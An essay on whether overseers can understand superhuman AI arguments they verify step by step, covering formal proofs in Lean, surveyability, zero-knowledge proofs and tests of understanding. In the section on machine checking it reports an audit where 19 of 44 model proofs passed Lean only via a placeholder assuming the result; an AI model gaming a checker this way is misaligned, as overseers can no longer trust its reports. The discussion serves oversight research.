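# Can humans understand superhuman arguments that they can verify step by step?

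## Superhuman arguments and what it means to check them step by step

A superhuman argument is one that no human could have produced unaided, because of its length, its difficulty or the ideas it uses. AI systems now produce such arguments, especially in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems, some working with mathematicians, settled a series of problems that had been open for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. Many of the proofs came in a form that a computer program can check line by line.

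Suppose an AI system recommends something important and supports it with an argument in many small steps. The overseer, the person or group who must decide whether to rely on the system's output, checks the steps directly or with a program, and every step passes. The overseer now has a strong reason to accept the conclusion. It is less clear whether the overseer also understands why the conclusion holds, or only has a better reason to take somebody's word for it. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, ends with the mathematical version of this problem, which is whether a reader would find a computer-verified proof of P ≠ NP satisfying without being able to understand it. P ≠ NP is the still unproved claim that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

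### Steps, formal proofs and kernels

A step is a single inference, small enough for someone to judge it correct or incorrect without reading the rest of the argument. The *Introduction* to Mathematics in Lean, a textbook on writing proofs that a computer can check, has a convenient example: if n is an even number, then so is m × n, whatever whole number m may be. In words, the proof is short. If n is even, it is twice some number k. Then m × n is twice m × k, so it is even too. Here is the same proof with each inference on its own line and its reason in brackets:

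1. m and n are natural numbers, and n is even. (Assumption.)
2. For some natural number k, n = 2 × k. (Line 1 and the definition of "even".)
3. m × n = m × (2 × k). (Line 2, putting 2 × k in place of n.)
4. m × (2 × k) = 2 × (m × k). (The order and grouping of factors do not change a product.)
5. m × n = 2 × (m × k). (Lines 3 and 4.)
6. m × n is even. (Line 5 and the definition of "even".)

A reader can judge line 4 without looking at line 2, and without knowing what the proof is for.

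How fine the steps need to be depends on the reader. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommends imagining a curious child who sits beside the author and asks "Why?" at every assertion. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) tries this on a calculus textbook's four-sentence proof that a function with a positive derivative is increasing. The first sentence picks two different points in an interval. Written as a separate numbered step, this has no justification, because the textbook's definition lets an interval consist of a single point. The fix is to write that it suffices to consider two such points. Questions about the next line lead back to a theorem 36 pages earlier that the proof uses without mentioning. In principle the questions can continue down to elementary axioms. At the other extreme, De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*,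 imagines extraterrestrials so advanced that they pass from the axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem in one easy step, a proof that would be of no use to a human reader.

A formal proof removes this dependence on the reader because it is written in a fixed logical language, where every step has to follow a stated rule. People write and check formal proofs in a program called a proof assistant, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean. In Lean, the proof about even numbers takes four instructions. One introduces m, n and k, another gives m × k as the number to double, a third substitutes 2 × k for n, and the last leaves the remaining algebra to an automatic procedure. Lean turns these instructions into a complete proof in its core language and passes it to the kernel, the small part of the program that its reliability depends on. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proofs,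 so a bug in the automatic procedure cannot get a false theorem accepted. Kernels can be very small. Hales (2014) reports in *Developments in Formal Proofs* that the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, takes about 400 lines of code.

Formalising an argument can also reveal a gap between its steps. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes submitting a long paper to a number theory journal, claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square has nine different square numbers as its entries. The reviewer suspected a hidden mistake but did not look for it, and instead advised Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who had never used Lean, to formalise the argument. Lean accepted the reductions, but for the last step Fukui had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over and never proved. A reader who checked only the written steps could have approved each of them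 without noticing the gap.

### Too long, too hard to find, or too unfamiliar

Some arguments are superhuman only because they are too long to read. Yu and Jia (2025) report in *Truth Without Comprehension* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, runs to hundreds of millions of elementary inferences. They assume, generously, that a person can read 1,000 inferences an hour. At that pace, a proof of a billion inferences would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work, even if every inference were easy. A theorem can have proofs of different lengths, so somebody may later find one short enough for people to read.

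Other arguments are short enough to read but were too hard for people to find. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different points add up to zero modulo 3. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until researchers had a language model write and improve programs that search for cap sets. Duede and Davey (2024) recount in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that one of those programs produced a set of 512. Nobody can follow how the model arrived at it, but checking the result is plain arithmetic. The set contains 130,816 pairs of points, and for each pair exactly one other point would bring the sum to zero, so one only has to confirm that this point is never in the set.

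The unit distance problem is a similar case, except that the result was a real argument rather than a list of points. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 a model from OpenAI refuted the expected answer. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) note in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that five mathematicians published a shortened version they had checked themselves on the day of the announcement. The mathematicians also traced the argument's crucial ideas to earlier human work. People had failed to find the argument for eighty years, but they could understand it once they saw it.

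There are few clear examples of arguments built on ideas that no person has. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed no new kind of mathematics. The hypothesis had looked like a candidate because, as Zador recalls, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between fields that nobody had yet made. Zador's report is weak evidence, since Zador is not a mathematician and mathematicians have only begun to read the proof. There are human precedents for ideas that only one person has. De Toffoli mentions William Thurston's work on geometry, which other mathematicians could judge only after absorbing a great deal of new material. They were still able to learn it, so people may be able to learn an idea even if it is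 new to everyone.

Splitting an argument into smaller steps helps more in some of these cases than in others. An argument that was only hard to find may need little splitting. Splitting a long argument makes each step easier to check but makes the whole argument even longer. When an argument uses unfamiliar ideas, a reader can confirm every line from the definitions and still not understand why anyone would want those definitions.

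### What "verifiable step by step" can mean

Checking an argument step by step can mean that a person could check any step. Duede and Davey imagine a program checking an enormous proof. At any moment, its users can say which inference it is checking, such as inference 15435, and that it is confirming that the inference applies a standard rule correctly. A person could check that inference, or any other, in the same way. But this is true even if nobody has read a single line. Spot checks also provide little assurance. One bad step is enough to break a proof, and if a proof of a billion steps contains just one, a random sample of 1,000 steps has a one in a million chance of including it.

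A stronger claim is that people have in fact checked every step. For long proofs, this usually means that many people each checked a part. The classification of the finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and according to Fukui no referee ever read the whole. De Toffoli discusses a condition that such proofs can still meet, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls transferability. A proof is transferable if an expert can check any step in it without having to take that step on someone else's word. Each expert still accepts most of the proof on the word of colleagues, so every step can have been checked by someone without any one person having checked them all.

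The remaining claim is that a machine has checked every step. The Riemann proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, is a recent example. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers over it and found all the steps valid. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no human has read all of the code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that machine checking is appealing because people have to trust only the checker, not the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof. But the proof has to be complete. The same paper cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs from one test of a model. Lean had compiled all 44, but those 19 contained a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result.

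### Trust, first-hand justification and understanding

Someone who has checked an argument, or had it checked, can relate to its conclusion in quite different ways. We can distinguish these ways using just the proof about even numbers.

Trust is believing a conclusion on the authority of a person or a machine, as when a pupil believes that m × n is even because the teacher said so. Philosophers call this testimony. It can be very well founded, and almost all of most people's knowledge of mathematics comes from it.

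A pupil who has gone through the six lines and found each one correct has first-hand justification, which means believing a conclusion because you followed the reasons for it yourself. De Toffoli asks for slightly more, that the person can also articulate and defend the argument. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede regard proofs as special because a person can check them without having to trust anyone. They write that proofs provide "non-testimonial reasons" for belief.

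Understanding an argument means grasping why its conclusion holds, which shows in being able to summarise, adapt and extend it. A pupil who understands the proof can say that the factor 2 in n is still there after multiplying by m. They will also notice that the proof doesn't depend on the number 2, so the same result holds for multiples of 3 or 7. None of the six lines states this, and a pupil could check them all without noticing it. Philosophers disagree about exactly what understanding is, but mathematicians often describe it this way. A report in Fortune (2026) on an AI result in algebra includes the suggestion that a person has understood a result once it fits in their brain, meaning they could work it out again from the underlying idea. By that standard, the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis brought no understanding when it appeared; McBurnett quotes the mathematician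 Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

It is contested whether a machine check gives first-hand justification or only a reason for trust. Duede and Davey argue that it can give more than trust, starting from the philosopher Tyler Burge's treatment of memory. A mathematician who remembers having proved a lemma relies on the remembered reasoning, without running an experiment on their own brain. In their view, a program plays the same role if it reasons as its users would, in a way they can follow. A proof-checker does this, even when the proof came from an AI model whose workings nobody can follow, so its users know the theorem by reasoning and not by evidence about how reliable computers are. Burge's contrasting case is a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody understands. A good track record gives others grounds to believe the genius, but only the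 kind they have for believing a reliable instrument.

The argument gives good reason to trust a transparent checker more than an opaque genius. On Duede and Davey's own account, though, the user learns that a correct proof exists and infers that the theorem is true. Unlike the pupil who read the six lines, the user has not followed the reasoning in the proof.

### Why mathematics is the clearest test

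In mathematics, a machine can determine exactly whether a step is correct. If an overseer is still puzzled after a complete check, sloppy checking is not the reason. Researchers can therefore study what checking alone contributes to understanding, which is much harder in fields where the checking itself is in doubt.

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended, as the Lean Language Reference warns in *Validating a Lean Proof*. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. If zero is allowed, the claim is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes an AI that overlooks the requirement that the numbers be positive and returns a formally certified disproof.

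This gap between the formal statement and its meaning is much wider for arguments about the world. Avigad (2020) explains in *Foundations* that to verify hardware or software, someone must first write a mathematical description of the system and a mathematical specification of how it should behave. The proof then connects the two. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what else such a proof depends on, including its assumptions and the match between the formal model and the system in use. Checking the steps of the proof cannot confirm that match. Kallel and El Louadi trace this point to a 1988 paper by James Fetzer: a derivation relates formal objects to each other, but the correspondence between a formal object and a physical machine is not a formal relation. An argument that an AI system is safe to release has a second problem of this kind, because someone must also decide what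 "safe" means in the specification.

Scientific and policy arguments pose a different difficulty because many of their steps are only probable. In a valid proof from true premises, the thousandth step is as certain as the first. But suppose each step of a fourteen-step policy argument has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, given that the earlier steps are. An overseer could reasonably accept every step, yet the chance that all fourteen are correct is 0.95^14, or about 49 per cent.

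Such steps are also hard to judge in isolation. A clinical trial may support the claim that a drug works until someone mentions a larger trial that found no effect, whereas no further fact can make a valid proof invalid. An overseer of a scientific argument has to check each step and also look for what is missing. This is one reason some proposals for overseeing AI, such as debate between two AI systems, give one system the job of finding what the other left out. Duede and Davey leave open whether anything like a transparent proof-checker could exist for science.

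## What understanding a proof adds to knowing it is correct

The mathematician Henri Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, compared reading a proof to watching a game of chess. A spectator who knows how the pieces move can confirm that every move is legal, but Poincaré thought this knowledge worth very little. To him, understanding the game meant knowing why the player chose one move when the rules allowed others. Similarly, he argued that a reader could confirm that every elementary operation in a proof is correct, and even memorize the operations in order, without understanding the proof.

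Other mathematicians, including William Thurston, Timothy Gowers and the group that published as Bourbaki, have also observed this. It is harder to say what the spectator lacks. Poincaré called it an "I know not what" that gives a proof its unity, and said that we see it by intuition. Philosophers have since tried to be more exact, usually by asking what a person who understands a proof can do.

### Two proofs about a chessboard

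A well-known chessboard puzzle is a good test of their answers. If you remove two diagonally opposite corner squares from an 8 × 8 board, 62 squares are left. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares?

Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, and the usual proof is very short. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

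A computer can reach the same conclusion without any colours. A domino could lie in 108 different places on this board, and the program treats each place as a yes-or-no question. Some domino must cover each square, and no two dominoes may overlap. Suppose the missing corners are a1 and h8. Because a2's neighbour a1 is missing, the domino on a2 must also cover either a3 or b2. If it covers b2, then b1 has no free neighbour except c1, so a domino must cover b1 and c1. The program continues like this, splitting into cases whenever no move is forced, until some uncovered square has no free neighbour left. Then it goes back and tries the next case. Once every case has ended this way, the program has proved that no covering exists. Each step is about as easy to check as the one about b1, and a reader could check them all without any idea why the cases kept failing.

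The refutation is also long. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard one for automatic provers, and later work on a rule called resolution confirmed this. Resolution combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C", and it can reproduce the case-splitting described above. In 2001 Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved that on a large board of 2n × 2n squares, every resolution refutation takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed positive number. Doubling the side of the board squares this bound, whereas the colouring proof stays the same length. Michael Alekhnovich proved a weaker bound, with the square root of n in place of n. Both results describe how the refutation grows with the board, and neither gives a figure for the 8 × 8 board, which a modern solver can handle.

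They also don't apply to machine proofs in general. Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere reported in 2019 that a solver with a stronger rule can find short proofs for large boards. The rule lets the program discard an arrangement if another would do just as well. For example, two horizontal dominoes that fill a 2 × 2 block could equally well be vertical, so the program can rule out the horizontal pair. After enough exclusions like this, little is left to refute. People can follow this swapping argument too, but it doesn't involve counting 32 squares against 30, which most people would give as the reason.

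It would be easy to conclude that the trouble with the first refutation is its length. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, has an example that suggests otherwise. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, then so is their product: 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and 65 is 8² + 1². One proof consists of a single identity, which anyone can confirm by multiplying out both sides:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

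Avigad finds that this leaves the result mysterious. A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Multiplying such a number by its mirror image, a − bi, gives its norm, a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so if x and y are each a sum of two squares, xy is too. This proof needs more theory, but a reader can see where the identity came from, because ac − bd and ad + bc are the two parts of the product (a + bi)(c + di). Both proofs are short and easy to check.

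### What a person who understands can do

The philosopher Alison Hills has drawn up a list of abilities that make up understanding why something is so, and develops the idea in the article "Understanding Why" (2016). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out six of them. Let p be the fact and q the reason for it. Someone who understands why p can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
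2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. conclude from a similar reason q′ that a similar fact p′ is true, or probably true;
5. give q as the explanation when told that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

On the chessboard, p is that dominoes cannot cover the remaining squares, and q is that more squares of one colour remain and each domino covers one square of each colour. A similar case would be a 10 × 10 board with two white squares missing, which has 50 black squares and 48 white ones. The fourth and sixth abilities matter most, because a person can acquire the others by memorising one explanation. Someone who has only checked the case-by-case refutation has the third ability, in a sense, since they can draw the conclusion from the refutation, but they would have to start the search again for the 10 × 10 board.

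In 2008, Avigad proposed a longer list of eleven abilities, specifically for proofs, without claiming that it was complete. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, sort these abilities into three groups. Five concern the plan of the proof: giving an overview, separating the key points from the routine ones, explaining why certain steps are natural, saying where the proof needs each assumption, and relating it to a simpler proof. Another four depend mostly on general mathematical skill: restating the proof in other terms, giving examples, calculating something the theorem only says exists, and drawing a diagram. Hamami and Morris assign the last two, defending individual steps against a sceptic and generalising the theorem, to verification.

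Checking a proof does not seem to be enough to generalise it. A person who has checked the refutation of the 8 × 8 board can defend every line of it to a sceptic, but that does not let them extend the result to other cases. The colouring proof generalises almost at once to any two missing squares of the same colour. To notice this, a reader has to see that the proof uses only the colour of the corners and not their position.

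In the 2026 chapter, Avigad explains why understanding should be studied in terms of abilities. At any moment, a person knows a fixed stock of definitions, theorems and proofs. Each point in a piece of reasoning has a huge number of possible next steps, and understanding lets the person use that stock to pick a good one. Avigad leaves aside how a brain produces these abilities, and is willing to look for them in communities and computer programs too.

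### The plan behind a proof

A list of abilities describes someone who already understands. Hamami and Morris want to describe how a person gets there, and their answer is that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its plan. In an earlier paper, Hamami and Morris (2019), in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, look for the plan in the people who produce a proof and not in the text. A plan begins with one aim, to show that the theorem is true, and breaks it into smaller aims until each can be met by a single inference. The result is a tree. For the colouring proof it looks like this:

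- Show that dominoes cannot cover the board.
  - Show that any set of dominoes covers equal numbers of black and white squares.
    - Infer that each domino covers one of each, since neighbouring squares differ in colour.
    - Infer that the totals are equal.
  - Show that the board has unequal numbers.
    - Infer that the two missing corners have the same colour.
    - Infer that 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain.
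  - Infer that no covering exists.

To reconstruct the plan, the reader has to recover the tree from the text and reproduce the reasoning that led from each aim to the smaller aims below it. For the chessboard, that includes working out why anyone would think about colours, which is not explained in the written proof. A reader might reason that trying out arrangements is hopeless, so it would help to find something that is the same for every domino wherever it lies, and the colours provide this. Someone who can draw the tree but cannot explain the choice of colours understands the proof partly, and on this account we can point to where in the tree their understanding stops.

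Hamami and Morris test the idea on a proof that James McKay published in 1959, which is easy to verify but hard to understand. A finite group is a finite set with a multiplication in which, among other things, every element has an inverse. The theorem is that if a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1, puts together lists that are rotations of each other, and counts the lists in two ways. The steps are easy to follow, but until the last lines a reader may wonder why anyone would think of those lists.

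McKay's introduction gives the missing reason by looking at p = 2. Every row of the group's multiplication table contains 1 exactly once. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so the 1s away from the diagonal come in pairs. If the table has an even number of rows, the number of 1s on the diagonal is therefore also even, and these 1s correspond to the solutions of x² = 1. The general proof uses lists of p elements instead of pairs, and rotates a list instead of swapping a and b. The introduction shows readers how they could have thought of the proof themselves, although the proof is just as correct without it.

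The machine refutation of the chessboard follows a simple plan: place a domino, follow what this forces, and go back when a square is stranded. On this account, a programmer who can reconstruct that plan and give good reasons for it understands the refutation rather well, but may have no idea why the board has no covering. Hamami and Morris describe understanding a proof as usually a precondition for understanding why its theorem is true, and a way of getting there. With a brute-force proof, a person can have the first kind of understanding without the second. This is awkward for the account, because a person who asks for an explanation normally wants to know why the theorem is true.

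People can understand a proof that no human planned. According to Hamami and Morris, readers only have to proceed as if a rational plan lay behind the proof, and they can sometimes construct a plan where the author had none. Some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs in number theory anticipated ideas from group theory, and later readers could give better reasons for the steps than Euler or Gauss could. The same might happen with proofs that an AI system found by a route nobody can follow.

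### What proofs are for

Avigad points out that mathematicians often prove the same theorem more than once, which would have little point if the only purpose of a proof were to establish the theorem. The best-known explanation is in Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He wrote that mathematicians succeed to the extent that they help people understand and think about mathematics. He compared wanting only answers to the experience of people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize that a list of primes was not what they wanted.

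In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle, Pythiagora, that could instantly tell any mathematician whether a statement was true. He argued that it would be a disaster for mathematics because proofs contain its methods, and he compared proofs to the roads of a bus network and theorems to the stops. Mathematicians trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, developed techniques that they now use on many other problems. If an oracle had answered "yes", they would have had no reason to develop those techniques.

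*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (Srivastava, 2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof in 1990, mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the ideas that made the human proof important. Those ideas now organise much of number theory.

These arguments are about what mathematics needs as a subject. For other purposes, knowing only whether a claim is true can be very useful. An engineer who asks whether a circuit can ever enter a certain faulty state may need only the answer. Mathematicians who know that a conjecture is true can stop looking for counterexamples and build on it. The lack of understanding becomes a problem later, when the circuit changes or when someone wants to apply the theorem to a case it does not quite cover.

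### A proof that reveals nothing else

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against mass-produced AI proofs, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) complain that a machine-verified proof conveys only one bit of information, whether it has been verified. This is almost literally true of zero-knowledge proofs, which the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. After checking one, the checker is almost certain that a claim is true but has learned nothing else.

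The standard example, due to Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson, concerns a network of points joined by lines. The prover claims to be able to colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For large networks such a colouring can be very hard to find. The prover has one and wants to convince the checker without giving it away, so they repeat the following round many times:

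1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so that all the red points might become blue, and then locks each point's colour in its own box.
2. The checker picks any line in the network.
3. The prover unlocks the two boxes at the ends of that line.
4. If the two colours are the same, or if a box holds something other than one of the three colours, the checker rejects the claim. Otherwise they begin again with new boxes and a new random swap.

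In practice, encryption does the job of the boxes.

Suppose the network has 100 lines and no such colouring exists, so the prover is lying. Whatever the prover puts in the boxes, at least one line will expose the lie. A checker who picks a line at random each round has at least a 1 in 100 chance of choosing such a line, so the prover escapes detection in that round with probability at most 0.99. Over 1,000 rounds, that probability falls to at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The checker can make the probability as small as they like by asking for more rounds.

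An honest prover reveals nothing about the colouring. In each round the checker sees two different colours in random order, which they could have produced alone by drawing two coloured balls from a bag. The prover reshuffles the colours before every round, so the checker can't combine the rounds to work out the whole colouring.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that the method extends from colouring problems to every claim that has a reasonably short, checkable proof. For example, one can translate "this theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines" into a network that has a three-colouring exactly when such a proof exists. A mathematician could therefore convince a colleague that they had a proof without showing any of it. Manuel Blum's 1986 paper *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* discusses this subject.

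This protocol is an extreme case, because the checker does not have to trust the prover but has not followed any reasons for the theorem either. In a Lean proof, anyone can read every line, so DeMillo and Lipton's single bit describes the boxes much better than it describes Lean. To show that a person can check the steps of a proof and still not understand it, we need an argument about someone who has read them all.

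### Why checking every step is not enough

The accounts above and the chessboard supply such an argument:

1. To check an argument step by step is to judge, for each step, whether it follows from the lines it cites.
2. Each of these judgements requires only the step, the lines it cites and the rules of inference.
3. To understand why the conclusion holds, a person must be able to say how the steps work together, for example which of them matter most and what would change if an assumption changed.
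4. Someone can make all the judgements in premise 2 correctly and still be unable to do what premise 3 requires.
5. Therefore someone can check every step of an argument without understanding why its conclusion holds.

The first two premises follow from what a step is. They fit formal proofs best, since readers of ordinary prose often need context to work out what a sentence means. The case-by-case refutation and the identity about sums of squares both support the fourth premise, which is only that someone can check a proof without understanding it. People who check a short proof usually gain some understanding, and experiments on readers would have to determine how much. A proof may also be too long for anyone to take in as a whole, but that is a separate problem, since the identity fits on one line.

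The third premise is the one that people dispute. Some would say that the person who checked the refutation lacks nothing important, because understanding is only a feeling. Understanding a proof can come with a feeling, and Avigad reports that the second proof about sums of squares gives even experts a warm glow. But people can have the feeling without understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a stranger trip and believes they caused the fall. The event makes perfect sense to the psychic, who still does not understand why the stranger fell. Students also take back claims to understand, saying they thought they understood a subject until they saw their grade. If understanding were just the feeling, their original claims would have been true, because they did have the feeling.

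The chessboard offers a case similar to the psychic's. A reader might feel sure that dominoes can't cover the remaining squares because corners are awkward places to lose squares. That reader would wrongly expect the same when the missing corners are a1 and h1, at the two ends of the bottom row. Three dominoes cover the rest of that row, and four cover each of the other seven.

A better objection accepts that understanding is real but holds that it is just more knowledge. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa defends such a view, arguing that knowing the right propositions is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. On this view, the only difference between a reader who understands the colouring proof and one who checked the refutation is that the first knows some further truths, such as that the colour of the missing squares is what matters. Hills replies that a person could have this extra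 knowledge and still lack the judgement to form new true beliefs about related cases. For example, a student who has memorised a hundred solved domino puzzles may be unable to solve a new one. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, takes a middle position, accepting that understanding why involves abilities but arguing that they are the same kind of cognitive abilities that ordinary knowledge requires, and so give no reason to treat understanding as a practical skill.

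Christoph Kelp raises a further difficulty for accounts of understanding based on abilities. A being that knew every truth and how all the truths support each other would seem to understand everything, even if it never drew an inference. Defenders of these accounts can reply that an unused ability is still an ability, or they can deny that such a being understands.

It makes little difference to the argument about checking who is right. If understanding is extra knowledge, a person can judge every step correctly and still miss the facts that make up that knowledge. For example, the fact that the two missing squares have the same colour does not appear in any line of the case-by-case refutation, so someone who has checked only those lines has not learned it. In that case, the third premise only needs rewording.

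### Abilities an overseer could test

An overseer can test whether anyone, including themselves, understands a proof, because understanding shows in what a person can do. Four tests follow from the accounts of Hills, Avigad, and Hamami and Morris.

The easiest test of understanding is to ask someone to summarise the proof without looking at it. A good summary of the colouring proof would say that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the board has more squares of one colour than the other. Someone who has only checked the refutation can accurately report that every case ended with a stranded square, but the same report would fit any other board that dominoes cannot cover. This is also the easiest test to pass without understanding the proof, since people can repeat a summary they got from someone else or from the AI system that wrote the argument.

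Dropping an assumption and asking what goes wrong is more revealing. Suppose the two missing squares can be anywhere on the board, not just at opposite corners. A person who understands the colouring proof will say that it still works if the squares have the same colour and fails if they differ. A careful person will add that the conclusion could be true even where the proof fails, so it might still be impossible to cover a board missing one square of each colour. In fact, dominoes can always cover such a board. Ralph Gomory noticed that a closed loop can be drawn through all 64 squares, with the colours alternating along it. Removing one square of each colour leaves two stretches of even length (or one, if the squares are neighbours on the loop), which dominoes can cover.

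Next, the overseer can ask to see the method used on a new problem. Can 25 straight tiles, each four squares long, cover a 10 × 10 board? The usual two colours don't settle this, because every tile covers two squares of each colour and the board has 50 of each. Someone who understands why the two colours worked before will look for another colouring in which every tile covers the same mix of colours. Four colours repeating in diagonal stripes have this property, since each tile covers one square of every colour. The 25 tiles would therefore cover 25 squares of each colour, but the board has 26 of one and 24 of another, so the tiles can't cover it.

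Finally, the overseer can plant an error and see whether the person finds it. Suppose the overseer changes the colouring proof so that it begins by removing any two corners, and leaves the rest unchanged. Someone who checks every line will object only when they reach the claim that the two missing squares have the same colour. A reader who understands the proof will be suspicious from the first line, because they know that a board without a1 and h1 can be covered, so no correct argument could prove otherwise.

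The questions have to be new to the person answering them, or they could answer from memory. Somebody also has to know the right answers, which is a problem if nobody understands the argument yet. Planting an error in the proof helps, because whoever planted it knows where it is even if they understand nothing else about the proof.

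## Surveyability: whether one mind can take in a whole proof

Even a one-line proof can puzzle a reader, but a reader who reaches the end of a long proof may also have forgotten how it began. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can go through it and take it in.

René Descartes suggested a remedy for forgetting in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished around 1628. Suppose someone has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. They saw each relation clearly, but to say how A relates to E they have to remember all four. Descartes recommended running through the series again and again, in one continuous movement of thought. Eventually they pass from the first relation to the last so quickly that memory plays almost no part, and they seem to see the whole series at once. This works well for the six-line proof about even numbers, but it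 is hard to imagine anyone doing it with 10,000 lines.

### How a reader's mistakes add up

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume accepted that the rules of mathematics are certain, but pointed out that people make mistakes in applying them. He observed that mathematicians grow more confident in a proof each time they run through it, and more confident still when their friends and other scholars approve of it. He concluded that they have a high probability that the proof is correct, which grows with every check.

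We can put Hume's point as a formula, though he gave none himself. Suppose a reader misjudges each step with probability e, independently of the other steps. The chance of judging all n steps correctly is then (1 − e)ⁿ. A reader who misjudges one step in 10,000 on average has a 99 per cent chance of judging every step of a 100-step proof correctly, but only about a 37 per cent chance for a 10,000-step proof. Unlike in the fourteen-step policy argument, every step here may be valid, and the doubt is about whether the reader has judged them all correctly.

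A second reading helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Both readers misjudge a given step with probability e², which is one in 100 million, so the chance that no step fools both of them is about 0.9999. But readings are rarely independent. People with the same training tend to find the same steps obvious, and they may all check less carefully if the author has a good reputation or if they already believe the theorem. If a step that fools one reader has an even chance of fooling the next, the chance that no step fools both falls to about 0.61.

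Hume went on to argue that our estimate of our own reliability is also fallible, as is our estimate of that estimate, and so on until no confidence remains. This part of the argument is much weaker, because a reader who is unsure of their error rate may have overestimated it as easily as underestimated it, so further doubts need not keep lowering their confidence. Also, the formula gives the chance that a reader made no slip, which can be far lower than the chance that the theorem is true.

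Ludwig Wittgenstein, in remarks from the late 1930s and early 1940s, required proofs to be surveyable for a different reason. He was more interested in whether a long proof is a proof at all than in how reliable it is. He held that people must be able to reproduce a proof and tell whether two copies of it are the same. If two people added two numbers in the thousands by writing them as rows of tally marks and counting, they would quite likely get different totals, and they would settle the matter by doing the sum in ordinary digits. They would be using the short calculation to decide what the long one should have given, so the long one can hardly be what makes them sure of the short one.

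Floyd (2023), in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, finds that all three thinkers share a concern that people must be able to communicate and reproduce a proof with certainty. But Wittgenstein's demand seems too strict as a description of how people use the word "proof", an objection that *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017) also makes. Mathematicians now routinely use the word for the argument behind the four-colour theorem, which nobody can reproduce in full by hand.

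### How the four-colour proof works

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England when he noticed that four colours were enough to make neighbouring counties differ, and he asked whether this was true of every map. The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but everyone who accepted it missed a fatal mistake that Percy Heawood found 11 years later (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*).

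The later proofs repair Kempe's plan. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. Kempe showed that every such map contains a country with five sides or fewer. If it has a country with three sides, remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its three neighbours has, so the map did not need five colours. If the country has four sides and its neighbours use all four colours, swapping two colours along a chain of countries can free a colour for it. For a country with five sides Kempe made two swaps at once, and Heawood showed that one swap can spoil the other.

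So the proof has to replace the pentagon with larger groups of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if one can always extend a four-colouring of the rest of the map to it, perhaps after some colour swaps. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set whose members are all reducible is enough to prove the theorem.

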